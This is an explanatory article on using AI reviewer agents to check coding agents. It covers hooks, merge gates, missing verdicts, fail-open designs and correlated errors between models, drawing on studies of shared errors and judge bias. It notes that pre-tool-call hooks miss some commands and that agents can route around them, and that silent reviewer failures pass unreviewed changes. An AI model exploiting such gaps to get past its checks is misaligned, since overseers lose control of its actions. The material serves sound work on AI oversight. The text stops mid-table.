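# Reviewer agents in multi-agent AI systems: when a second model reduces risk, and how to keep its failures from stopping the work

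## What reviewer agents do and the two ways they can fail

A reviewer agent is an AI agent that judges the output or proposed actions of another AI agent. This arrangement is most common in software development, where an implementing agent writes or changes code and a reviewer agent reads the result and lists the problems it finds. Both may run on the same model, or the reviewer may run on a model from a different company. Software teams use reviewer agents largely because coding agents produce more code than people have time to read. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives another reason, which is that nobody can assume a code-writing system is correct or trustworthy, so something has to check its output. How useful the check is depends on how good the reviewer's judgement is and on what happens to the work when the reviewer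 crashes without delivering a judgement.

### From chatbot to agent

Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can also act. It is a language model inside a program, called the harness, that gives the model tools for tasks such as reading and editing files, running commands or searching the web. The model can reply with a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which requests the next step, and so on until the task is complete. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, a user types "fix the failing tests". The agent might then run the tests, read the error messages, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again.

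A session is one continuous conversation with an agent. A new session starts without the history of earlier ones, so a reviewer in a new session sees the code but none of the reasoning that led to it. A review by the same model in a new session is called a fresh-context review, and a review by a different model is called a cross-model review.

Permission rules and sandboxes both limit what an agent can do. Permission rules determine whether a command may run. A sandbox, which the operating system enforces, restricts the files and network addresses a command can reach while it runs. Anthropic treats the two as separate layers in its Claude Code glossary.

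The model usually runs on its maker's servers. The harness reaches it through an API (application programming interface), which lets programs send each other requests, and must include a login or key with each request. Keys expire, and accounts run out of credit. Two agents from different companies normally need two logins.

A hook is a program that the harness runs at a set point in the agent's work, such as before a tool call, after a file edit or at the end of a turn. If a team attaches a reviewer to a hook, the review runs every time the implementing agent reaches that point, whether or not it asks for one.

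### A change to a payment service

Suppose an online shop wants its payment service, the program that charges cards and sends refunds, to support partial refunds. A developer gives the task to a coding agent from one company. The agent works in a sandbox, edits a dozen files, adds tests, runs them, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the team's shared code. A model from another company reviews the pull request and reports what it finds. Then a person or an automatic rule merges the change, and the new version starts handling real payments and refunds. But when the bank responds late, the new code sends the request again, and the customer gets the refund twice. The agent's tests all pass because none of them simulates a late response.

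Payment code is a natural candidate for a second review. Harjot Gill, who runs the AI review company CodeRabbit, listed it first among the changes that should go to an engineer who owns the area, whoever wrote the code (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

Some products already pair models from two companies. GitHub, the code-hosting site, sells a command-line coding agent with a built-in critic called the rubber duck. The critic runs on a different model from the session, so a GPT model may criticise the plans, code and tests of a Claude session (GitHub, *About the rubber duck agent*). Since May 2026, GPT sessions can also have a Claude critic (GitHub, 2026). OpenAI's Codex plugin for Claude Code likewise makes one company's agent available inside the other's.

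Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, counted 45,269 public pull requests that one AI product wrote and another reviewed, about 1.6% of the agent-written pull requests they could identify. The quarterly count rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third. These counts are lower bounds, and they distinguish products, not models, so some pairs may share an underlying model. It seems much more common for agents to review their own code. Kerner reported that 47% of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders in a survey sponsored by CodeRabbit said their organisations rely on this.

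### Reviewing finished work and approving actions

Programmers use the word "review" for two jobs. The first is checking finished work, as in the payment example, where the reviewer judges whether the completed edits should be merged. The second is judging an action before it runs. For example, the implementing agent might, halfway through its work, request a command that deletes a table from the live payments database, and a person or a system has to decide whether to allow it. Separate models can do this job too, as in Codex Auto-review and Claude Code's auto mode.

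The jobs differ mainly in how much harm a late answer does. A review of the refund code is useful at any time before the merge, but an approval decision is useless if it arrives after the table is gone. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can undo the edits, but Anthropic warns that actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments can't be undone this way. Approvals also need to be faster. Anthropic's managed review service takes 20 minutes on average, which is acceptable once per pull request but not for each of several dozen commands.

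The hooks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, show where each job fits. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, a hook that runs before a tool call can deny the call, and another can answer approval requests. A hook that runs after a tool call can inspect the output but cannot reverse what the tool did. A hook at the end of a turn suits checks on finished work. OpenAI adds that the hook before a tool call is not a complete barrier, because it misses some shell commands and the agent can often do equivalent work through another tool.

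### Advice and gates

A review can inform a decision or control it. GitHub's rubber duck only advises. It can read the code but not edit it, and the main agent decides what to do with the criticism, even when the critic labels an issue "blocking".

A gate holds a change back until the review has approved it. GitHub offers one for code quality, which disables the merge button if an automatic check finds problems below the standard set by the repository's administrators. Whether a reviewer acts as a gate depends more on the rule applied to its findings than on the model. Anthropic's managed service, described in its *Code Review* documentation, posts comments on the lines where it finds problems, but its status on the pull request always ends as "neutral", so it never stops a merge on its own. It also publishes a count of findings by severity that other programs can read. The shop could make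 this reviewer part of a gate by writing a short script that refuses to merge the refund change while the count of important findings is above zero.

### Recall and precision

Suppose the refund change contains ten defects, and the reviewer posts eight findings, six of which identify real defects. Recall is the share of defects that the reviewer finds, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of findings that are real defects, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. Four defects stay in the code, and the developer spends time on two false alarms.

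A team can usually buy more of one with less of the other. With an instruction to report every suspicion, the reviewer might post twenty findings and catch nine of the ten defects. Recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 45%. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall, on the grounds that developers stop using a noisy reviewer. They wanted each finding to be worth more than it costs, and wrote the value of a finding as

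P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a correct finding saves an hour, checking any finding takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. The longer list has twelve extra findings, of which three are real. Each extra finding loses ten minutes on average (0.25 × 60 − 10 − 0.75 × 20 = −10), so the reviewer does better to leave them out. If a missed defect in refund code takes ten hours to clean up, each extra finding there saves 125 minutes on average. A shop should therefore tolerate more false alarms on its payment service than on its help pages.

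Recall is harder to measure than precision, because nobody has a full list of the defects outside a test with known ones. Companies often count how code authors react to comments instead. Trębacz and colleagues found that authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That rate is a rough guide to precision, but it doesn't measure how many defects the reviewer missed.

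### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

A verdict is the reviewer's usable decision: an approval, a rejection or a list of findings. The reviewer can wrongly approve the refund code with the double payment still in it, or it can object to sound code. UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a lecture on pairing Claude with Codex, gives an example of a mistaken objection. The reviewer complains that no test covers two customer organisations with the same user number. The implementing agent points to a test that covers this case and fails on the old code, and the reviewer checks the evidence in the next round. Mistaken objections do more harm when the reviewer can rewrite the work. LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026) describes an experiment with 116 programming tasks in which Codex repaired three of Claude's failed solutions and broke thirteen correct ones.

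A reviewer can also fail to return a usable verdict. Its login may have expired, or it may have crashed, run past its time limit or returned text that the next program could not read. Anthropic lists several such cases for its own review service. After an internal error or a timeout, the service posts no findings and does not retry automatically. When an organisation reaches its monthly spending cap, the service skips the review and notes this in a comment. It does not block the merge in any of these cases, so the refund change can go through unreviewed unless the shop has added a gate.

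Missing verdicts are easy to mistake for approvals, because a good reviewer often makes no comment. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, makes none in 29% of its code reviews, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, and the company regards this as a strength. In those cases the reviewer found nothing worth raising, but a reviewer that crashes also leaves no comments. Anthropic's service gives the status "neutral" after both clean and failed reviews, so a reader has to look at the title to tell them apart. Codex treats a hook that exits normally with no output as a success, so a review script that hides its own errors would let every change pass. GitHub's rubber duck avoids part of the problem by stating explicitly when it has found no issues.

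The confusion is most dangerous when no person also reviews the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular public repositories. It found no recorded review for 61% of them, and 59% of the rest had reviews from AI agents only. Some developers may have read the code without recording a review. But where only AI agents left reviews, a silent failure of the AI reviewer would have removed the only recorded check.

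The two failures need different remedies. Wrong verdicts call for better judgement, which can come from a more capable reviewer, more context, tests that the reviewer can run, or a model that is less likely to make the implementing agent's mistakes. None of these helps when the login has expired. Missing verdicts call for failure isolation, which means running the reviewer so that its crash cannot also crash the implementing agent, and for a fallback that the team has chosen in advance. The change can go ahead with a visible mark that it is unreviewed (the system fails open), it can wait (the system fails closed), or it can pass to another reviewer or a person. It is reasonable for the refund change to wait for the engineer who owns the payment code, but making a spelling correction on a help page wait would waste an afternoon. A fallback does not help when the reviewer confidently approves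 the double refund, because the rest of the system treats that approval as a successful review.

Missing verdicts probably don't occur at random, so their average rate can understate the harm they do. If they were random, a reviewer with 60% recall that answered 95% of requests would still find 57% of the defects, assuming the unanswered changes went through. But an expired login stops every review until somebody renews it. Large, complicated changes take longer to review, so they are more likely to hit a time limit, and they are also where a team would most want a review. A reviewer from a second company may catch errors that the first company's models tend to share, but it adds another login and another service, and either can fail while the implementing agent is working normally.

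## Independence: why two models miss the same errors

If two reviewers each miss half the defects in a change, together they may miss a quarter of them, half, or hardly any, depending on how many of the same defects they miss. Language models fail on the same cases much more often than they would by chance, and choosing a model from another company reduces the overlap less than one might hope.

### Independent failures

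Two reviewers fail independently if learning that one missed a defect doesn't change the chance that the other missed it. The chance that both miss it is then the product of their miss rates. If each misses half of all defects, that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

A more general formula allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Let x be a case, such as one defect, and let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that reviewers A and B fail on it. (They are probabilities because a model may catch a defect on one run and miss it on the next.) As long as neither reviewer sees the other's output, both fail on x with probability a(x)b(x). The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen case is the average of this product over all cases, which works out as

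P(both fail) = ā × b̄ + Cov(a, b).

Here ā and b̄ are the average failure rates, and the covariance, Cov(a, b), is the average of (a(x) − ā)(b(x) − b̄). Expanding this gives the average of a(x)b(x) minus ā × b̄, which is the same formula rearranged. The covariance is positive if the cases that are unusually hard for A tend to be unusually hard for B, zero if the failures are independent, and negative if A tends to do well where B does badly.

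Suppose the shop's payment code contains 100 defects. Fifty are easy, and each reviewer misses an easy one 10% of the time. The other fifty are hard, like the refund that goes out twice when the bank responds late, and each reviewer misses a hard one 90% of the time. Each reviewer still misses 50% overall. But both miss 1% of the easy defects and 81% of the hard ones, so on average 41 defects get past the pair, instead of the 25 expected if their misses were independent. The covariance of their misses is 0.16. On average, reviewer A misses 50 defects and reviewer B finds only nine of those, even though B finds 50% of the full set. If B instead missed 90% of the easy defects and 10% of the hard ones, only nine of the 100 would get past both.

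Eckhardt and Lee used this kind of model in 1985 to explain why we should not expect separately written programs to fail independently. They assumed that both programs come from the same development process, so a and b are the same function. The covariance is then the variance of a, which cannot be negative, so the pair fails together more often than independent programs would, unless every case is equally hard. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller let the two programs come from different processes, for example with different languages or algorithms. The functions a and b can then differ, so the covariance can be negative and the pair can fail together less often than independent programs would. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), Almeida, Gashi and colleagues apply both models to AI-written code and describe exact independence as possible but probably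 unlikely.

Two runs of one model with the same instructions fit Eckhardt and Lee's assumption, so their errors should overlap. Two different models fit Littlewood and Miller's assumption, under which the covariance between their errors could be positive or negative, and only measurement can determine its sign and size.

### Making a mistake and overlooking it

In the example above, two reviewers miss the same defect. When a team has only one reviewer, the overlap that matters is between the mistakes the implementing agent makes and the mistakes the reviewer misses. The formula still applies, with a(x) as the chance that the implementing agent makes a mistake on task x and b(x) as the chance that the reviewer would miss it.

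Suppose half of the shop's tasks are easy and half are hard. The implementing agent makes a mistake on 2% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. The reviewer overlooks 20% of mistakes on easy tasks and 80% on hard ones, or 50% averaged over tasks. If the two models' errors were independent, 5% of tasks would end with an undetected mistake. In fact 7.4% do, so the reviewer overlooks 74% of the mistakes this agent makes. A team that had measured the reviewer on defects spread evenly over its tasks would expect a recall of 50% and get 26%.

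A model that makes a mistake won't necessarily overlook it when reviewing its work, because writing and checking are different tasks. An agent that forgets about late bank responses while editing a dozen files may think of them when its only job is to look for duplicate payments. Most studies of shared errors have models answer the same questions or write the same programs. This shows how alike the models are at doing a task, but less about how well one model reviews another's work. Song's cross-model review experiment, described in the next section, examines that question.

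### Programs written from one specification

Engineers tried to cover one program's mistakes with another long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The method depends on separate teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

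Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of inputs, yet on some inputs eight of them failed at once. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports 1,255 inputs on which two or more programs failed, when about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson had suspected that failures would overlap, because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, such as boundary conditions. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

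Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, which ran a total of 23 models, and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million random inputs, 27 never failed, but at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times. The expected number was 115 if the programs failed independently.

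Most of the faulty programs failed on the same piece of geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, a program needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger. Several agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages. A smaller group of failures occurred because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle.

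Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 groups of three programs. Mean failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for triples. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But the drop in the mean overstates the benefit of voting, because one very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs average about 173 failures each, so voting reduced failures by roughly a quarter compared with a typical program. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of triples.

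No triple failed more than 419 times. That is also the number of inputs, in each language, that made two or more programs fail. A vote corrects an error only if no second member makes it, so the failures that survived voting probably came from the shared geometry mistake. Every accepted program from OpenAI's Codex ran without failures, so any one of them did at least as well as the best triple, though a team could not have known this in advance.

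### Two larger tests of model-written code

The missile program is a single task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the rest in pairs. If one program fails six of 30 tests and another fails five, they would share one failure on average by chance (6 × 5 / 30). The actual overlap averaged about two standard deviations above chance, and it was significantly above chance in 66% of pairs. The excess grew to 3.4 standard deviations on edge cases (such as inputs of the maximum permitted size), which are often what a team most wants a reviewer to catch.

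Voting slightly raised the share of problems solved completely, from 88% for single programs to 90% for groups of three and 91% for groups of five. Nogueira and colleagues compared each increase with the gain expected if the same programs had failed independently. Groups of three achieved 43% of that expected gain, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that asking the same model to "think differently" is a poor substitute for using a second model. Even so, the best pairing of two models solved 97% of problems, slightly fewer than the 98% that the stronger model solved alone.

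They also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem about a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying error of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Programs can therefore look more diverse in testing than they are.

Almeida and colleagues measured something closer to what a reviewer adds. They counted a pair of programs as failing on an input only if both failed, much as a defect escapes only if nobody catches it. For three contest problems, they used programs written by 14 models and thousands of solutions that people had submitted before AI coding tools were common. Pairs of model-written programs generally failed together more often than independent programs would, and so did pairs of human-written ones. Mixed pairs usually did better. On a problem about factorials,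 in pools where the average program failed on one input in 100,000, pairing two human programs cut the failure rate 212-fold and pairing two model-written programs cut it 119-fold. Pairing one of each cut it 407-fold, still far less than the 100,000-fold reduction that independent failures would have given.

On another problem, some mixed pairs did better than independent programs would, an example of the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller allowed for. This can happen when test cases that are hard for people are easy for models. On one group of 3,725 cases, human programs failed about 43% of the time, while those from commercial models failed only about 2.5% of the time. The result is encouraging for teams that keep a human reviewer, but Almeida and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the largest ratios. In one pool, pairing human programs with those of weak models produced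 a more than 2.9 million-fold improvement, almost entirely because the human programs were reliable on their own.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The best-known figure on shared errors comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which studied more than 350 models and reported that models "agree 60% of the time when both models err". The 60% is an average over pairs of models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. For each pair, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong option. Each question has three wrong options, so random choice among them would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

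The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err, not how often both err. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, with ten questions in common. If their errors were independent, we would expect this overlap (0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10), so the covariance is zero. If they pick the same wrong option on six of the ten, they agree 60% of the time when both err, but the second model errs on only 10% of the questions the first gets wrong. The figure therefore does not imply that a second model misses 60% of the first model's errors.

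The figure does matter for a reviewer that works out its own answer and compares it with the implementing agent's. The reviewer objects when the answers differ, which prompts another look, but it approves a wrong answer if it has made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers to mark another's. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever they matched its own. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

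Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at such judges more closely. Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they are otherwise unrelated. Goel and colleagues therefore measured

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

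where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. A score of zero means that the models are no more alike than independent ones, and a positive score means that they make similar mistakes. The measure also takes account of which wrong answer a model prefers and how strongly.

They then asked nine models to mark other models' written answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. Some of this preference could be deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but it remained for all nine judges after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Meta model's. But the Meta model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51%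 correct against 41%. Preventing a model from judging its own work is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The first two studies compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions, while Nogueira and colleagues compared which tests the models' programs failed. The multiple-choice studies also used models from early 2025 or before. It is unclear whether today's coding agents make more or less similar mistakes as they become more capable.

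### Does a different company mean independent errors?

A reviewer from another company is only slightly less likely to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that, other things being equal, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. These differences are small compared with the gap between 33% and 60%, which remains for models from different companies.

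The most direct test is by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from five families judge the same true and false claims, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. To compare families, they used a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36), on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second type of probe, it was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

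*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a similarly modest difference for 15 recent commercial and open models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ron and colleagues' experiment also allows a comparison, since most of its coding agents ran models from different companies.

| Study | Measure | Same family or agent | Different family or agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | Correlation of errors | 0.36 | 0.26 |
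| Gorbett and colleagues | False claims that both models accept | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Chen | Correlation of errors, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Correlation of errors, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Ron and colleagues | Pairs of faulty programs that fail on exactly the same inputs | 65% | 55% |

All but one of these measures describe how alike two models' errors are, and a team cares more about how many errors get past both. Gorbett and colleagues connect the two by rewriting the covariance formula in terms of the correlation ρ. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, then

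P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two reviewers each miss 20% of defects, they both miss the same 9.8% with the same-family correlation of 0.36, and the same 8.2% with the cross-family correlation of 0.26. A small loss of accuracy can cancel this gain. If the reviewer from the other company misses 30% of defects, both miss 10.8%, and the team would do better with two reviewers from the first company. Even so, a pair never misses more defects than its better reviewer would alone.

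Models from different companies can still miss the same errors for several reasons. They learn from much of the same public text and code, which Almeida and colleagues suggest is a likely source of shared biases. Some problems are harder than others, so both models are more likely to get them wrong. Both models also usually work from the same specification. If the shop's description of partial refunds does not mention late bank responses, neither model has been told to consider them. In that case, a better description or an extra test may help more than using a model from a second company.

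Adding further reviewers runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, with the majority view of 100 people as the standard. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

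where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.39, the panel is worth 2.18 votes. The same formula gives about 1.4 votes for two judges. The difficulty of the items for people, measured by how much the 100 annotators disagreed, explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, so the models seem to have shared weaknesses of their own.

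Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models in a large group fail together. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found that all 67 failed on 5.2% of them, about two and a half times what a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems. But when every available model fails on a problem, using one of them to review another won't help.

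Results also vary widely between pairs of models. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair and the dataset. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the least similar pair, one model from OpenAI and one from Google, achieved 59% of the gain that independence would have given with three programs, compared with 44% for mixed groups in general. The choice of second model therefore matters a good deal, but the company name is a weak guide. A better guide is a test on defects the team has already found and fixed, ideally ones its own implementing agent introduced. The shop could run each candidate reviewer on old versions of its payment code, from before the fixes, and count how many of those defects the candidate misses.

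## Detection: what a second reviewer finds

When the shop sends its refund code to another company's model, up to four things change. The reviewer starts in a fresh context and has different weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It may also be more capable than the implementing agent or have different information, such as the rest of the repository or the results of running the code. If the reviewer finds the double refund, any of these differences could be the reason. Only the different weights are a reason to use another company's model. The shop could get the other three without a second company by starting a new session, paying for a stronger model or running more tests.

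### How much a single reviewer finds

When tested on code with known defects, AI reviewers miss most of them. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 584 known bugs in open-source projects to the pull requests that introduced them, and had AI agents review those pull requests. The best agents found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found 8.1%. People had already merged these pull requests, so the projects' own checks had missed the bugs.

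*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) used a different standard, the problems that human reviewers had pointed out in 100 pull requests. None of the eight models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much older GPT-4o, found more than 31% of them. Human reviewers miss defects too, and finding a defect they had not mentioned did not raise a model's recall.

Both figures are recall. Some studies combine recall with precision in one score, called F1:

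F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The reviewer in the first section, with 75% precision and 60% recall, has an F1 score of 67%. When it reports every suspicion, with 45% precision and 90% recall, its F1 score is 60%. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so the shorter list scores higher even for refund code, where a missed defect does far more harm than a false alarm.

### An experiment with planted errors

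Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tried to separate the effects of context, model and information. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted 150 errors, five in each artifact, including wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions. Reviewers looked for the errors under ten conditions, and each artifact was reviewed three times per condition, for a total of 900 sessions. Four conditions used Claude. The other six used GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash from Google, each with and without the request that produced the artifact. A program then matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

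Song excluded 30 sessions of doubtful origin and 14 that had failed. The remaining sessions gave these averages:

| Reviewer | Original request visible | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, new session | No | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same conversation | Yes | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
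| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, new session | Yes | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, same conversation, second pass | Yes | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A fresh context made little difference. Claude scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the conversation where it had written the artifact, a gap that chance could easily explain. The new session didn't clearly change which errors Claude found, either. Song measured overlap as the number of errors both reviews found, divided by the number at least one found. Claude's reviews in the old conversation and those in a new one overlapped by 60%, within the range of 52% to 62% for two reviews under the same condition. An earlier paper by Song had reported a clear advantage for new sessions, but that advantage appeared in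 only the first of three runs.

### What a different model adds

The best outside reviewer, GPT-5.4, scored 32.3%, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a new session. This difference was not statistically significant either. The stronger argument for a second model is that it found some errors Claude missed. In the first run, Claude in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors. GPT-5.4, with the same prompt, found 64, including 35 that Claude had also found. Together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two new-session reviews by Claude together found only 64, or 42.7%, and the difference between the two pairs was significant (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons).

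But a single review by GPT-5.4 also found 64 errors, as many as Claude found in two. The mixed pair may therefore have found more because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, whatever it was paired with. Song checked this on the 29 artifacts where every session worked. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, which is not a significant difference. The first run was also favourable. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

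The covariance formula shows how far the two reviewers were from independent. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed about 54 (150 × 94/150 × 86/150). In fact both missed 65. The covariance is

65/150 − (94/150 × 86/150) = 0.074,

which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. This is close to the 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues measured between model families on a very different task. GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the errors, but only 31% of those that Claude had missed (29 of 94). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer brought in two more errors.

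The outside models' advantage depended on the type of artifact. On tutorials, all six outside conditions scored higher (30.1% to 42.1%) than all four Claude conditions (17.4% to 24.5%). On code, Claude in a new session did best, with 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors in code (40.0% against 36.7%) but scored lower because it raised more false alarms. A team that worries mainly about missed defects could reasonably prefer GPT-5.4 for code too. The reversal between tutorials and code needs a larger test, since there were only ten artifacts of each type and these scores have no error margins.

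About 9% of the outside models' unmatched findings seemed to be false alarms caused by gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge. Most of these claimed that a tool or feature did not exist when it did. If the shop's code uses a new version of the bank's interface, the shop can expect similar objections from a reviewer that has never seen that version.

The experiment is limited as evidence about code review, most importantly because Claude planted the errors. The main reason to use another company's model is that a model may miss mistakes it makes unintentionally, and planted errors can't test this. The experiment also used only one generator, so it is unknown whether the results would hold for code written by GPT-5.4. Song, who worked alone, did not check the matching program by hand. The program could credit a finding just for naming the right line, and it counted any real defect that Claude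 had not planted as a false alarm. It also compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, because all the artifacts were in Korean. The 56.7% and 42.7% come from the first run, in which 20 of Claude's 30 new-session reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted Claude's findings.

Song also looked for the effect in 12 news articles with 43 errors identified by professional fact-checkers. In three reviews each, Claude found 56% of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 77%. Together they found 86%, but that figure pools six reviews, so some of the gain would have come from repetition alone. On public data about errors in older models' answers, two reviews by different models found only 0.5 percentage points more of the errors than two reviews by one model, which is indistinguishable from no gain.

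### Mistakes that agents make by themselves

OpenAI's code reviewer offers some evidence on mistakes that nobody planted, because the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Pull request authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. But the gap would also appear if the reviewer were slightly worse at judging its own model's code, or if people took less trouble over code they did not write.

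They also measured how recall depends on the reviewing budget, the amount of computation the reviewer may use. The test set contained problems that an earlier OpenAI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems, and a bigger budget mostly reduced false alarms. But recall was consistently higher on human-written code than on code from Codex, and it fell faster on Codex code as the budget shrank.

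This is some evidence that a model has more trouble finding its own mistakes, but it isn't conclusive. The two kinds of code may differ in other ways, and no outside model reviewed them for comparison. The test set also leaves out the worst blind spots, the defects that all of OpenAI's reviewers miss, because it includes only problems that one of those reviewers had already caught.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the study behind LeadDev's article, compared reviewers from two companies on mistakes that had not been planted. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems, then reviewed both sets of solutions in new sessions. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code, and it had to return either the original program or a corrected one. A program counted as correct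 if it passed hidden tests.

| Writer | Passed alone | After review by Claude | After review by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83 (71.6%) | 104 (89.7%): 26 repaired, 5 broken | 98 (84.5%): 21 repaired, 6 broken |
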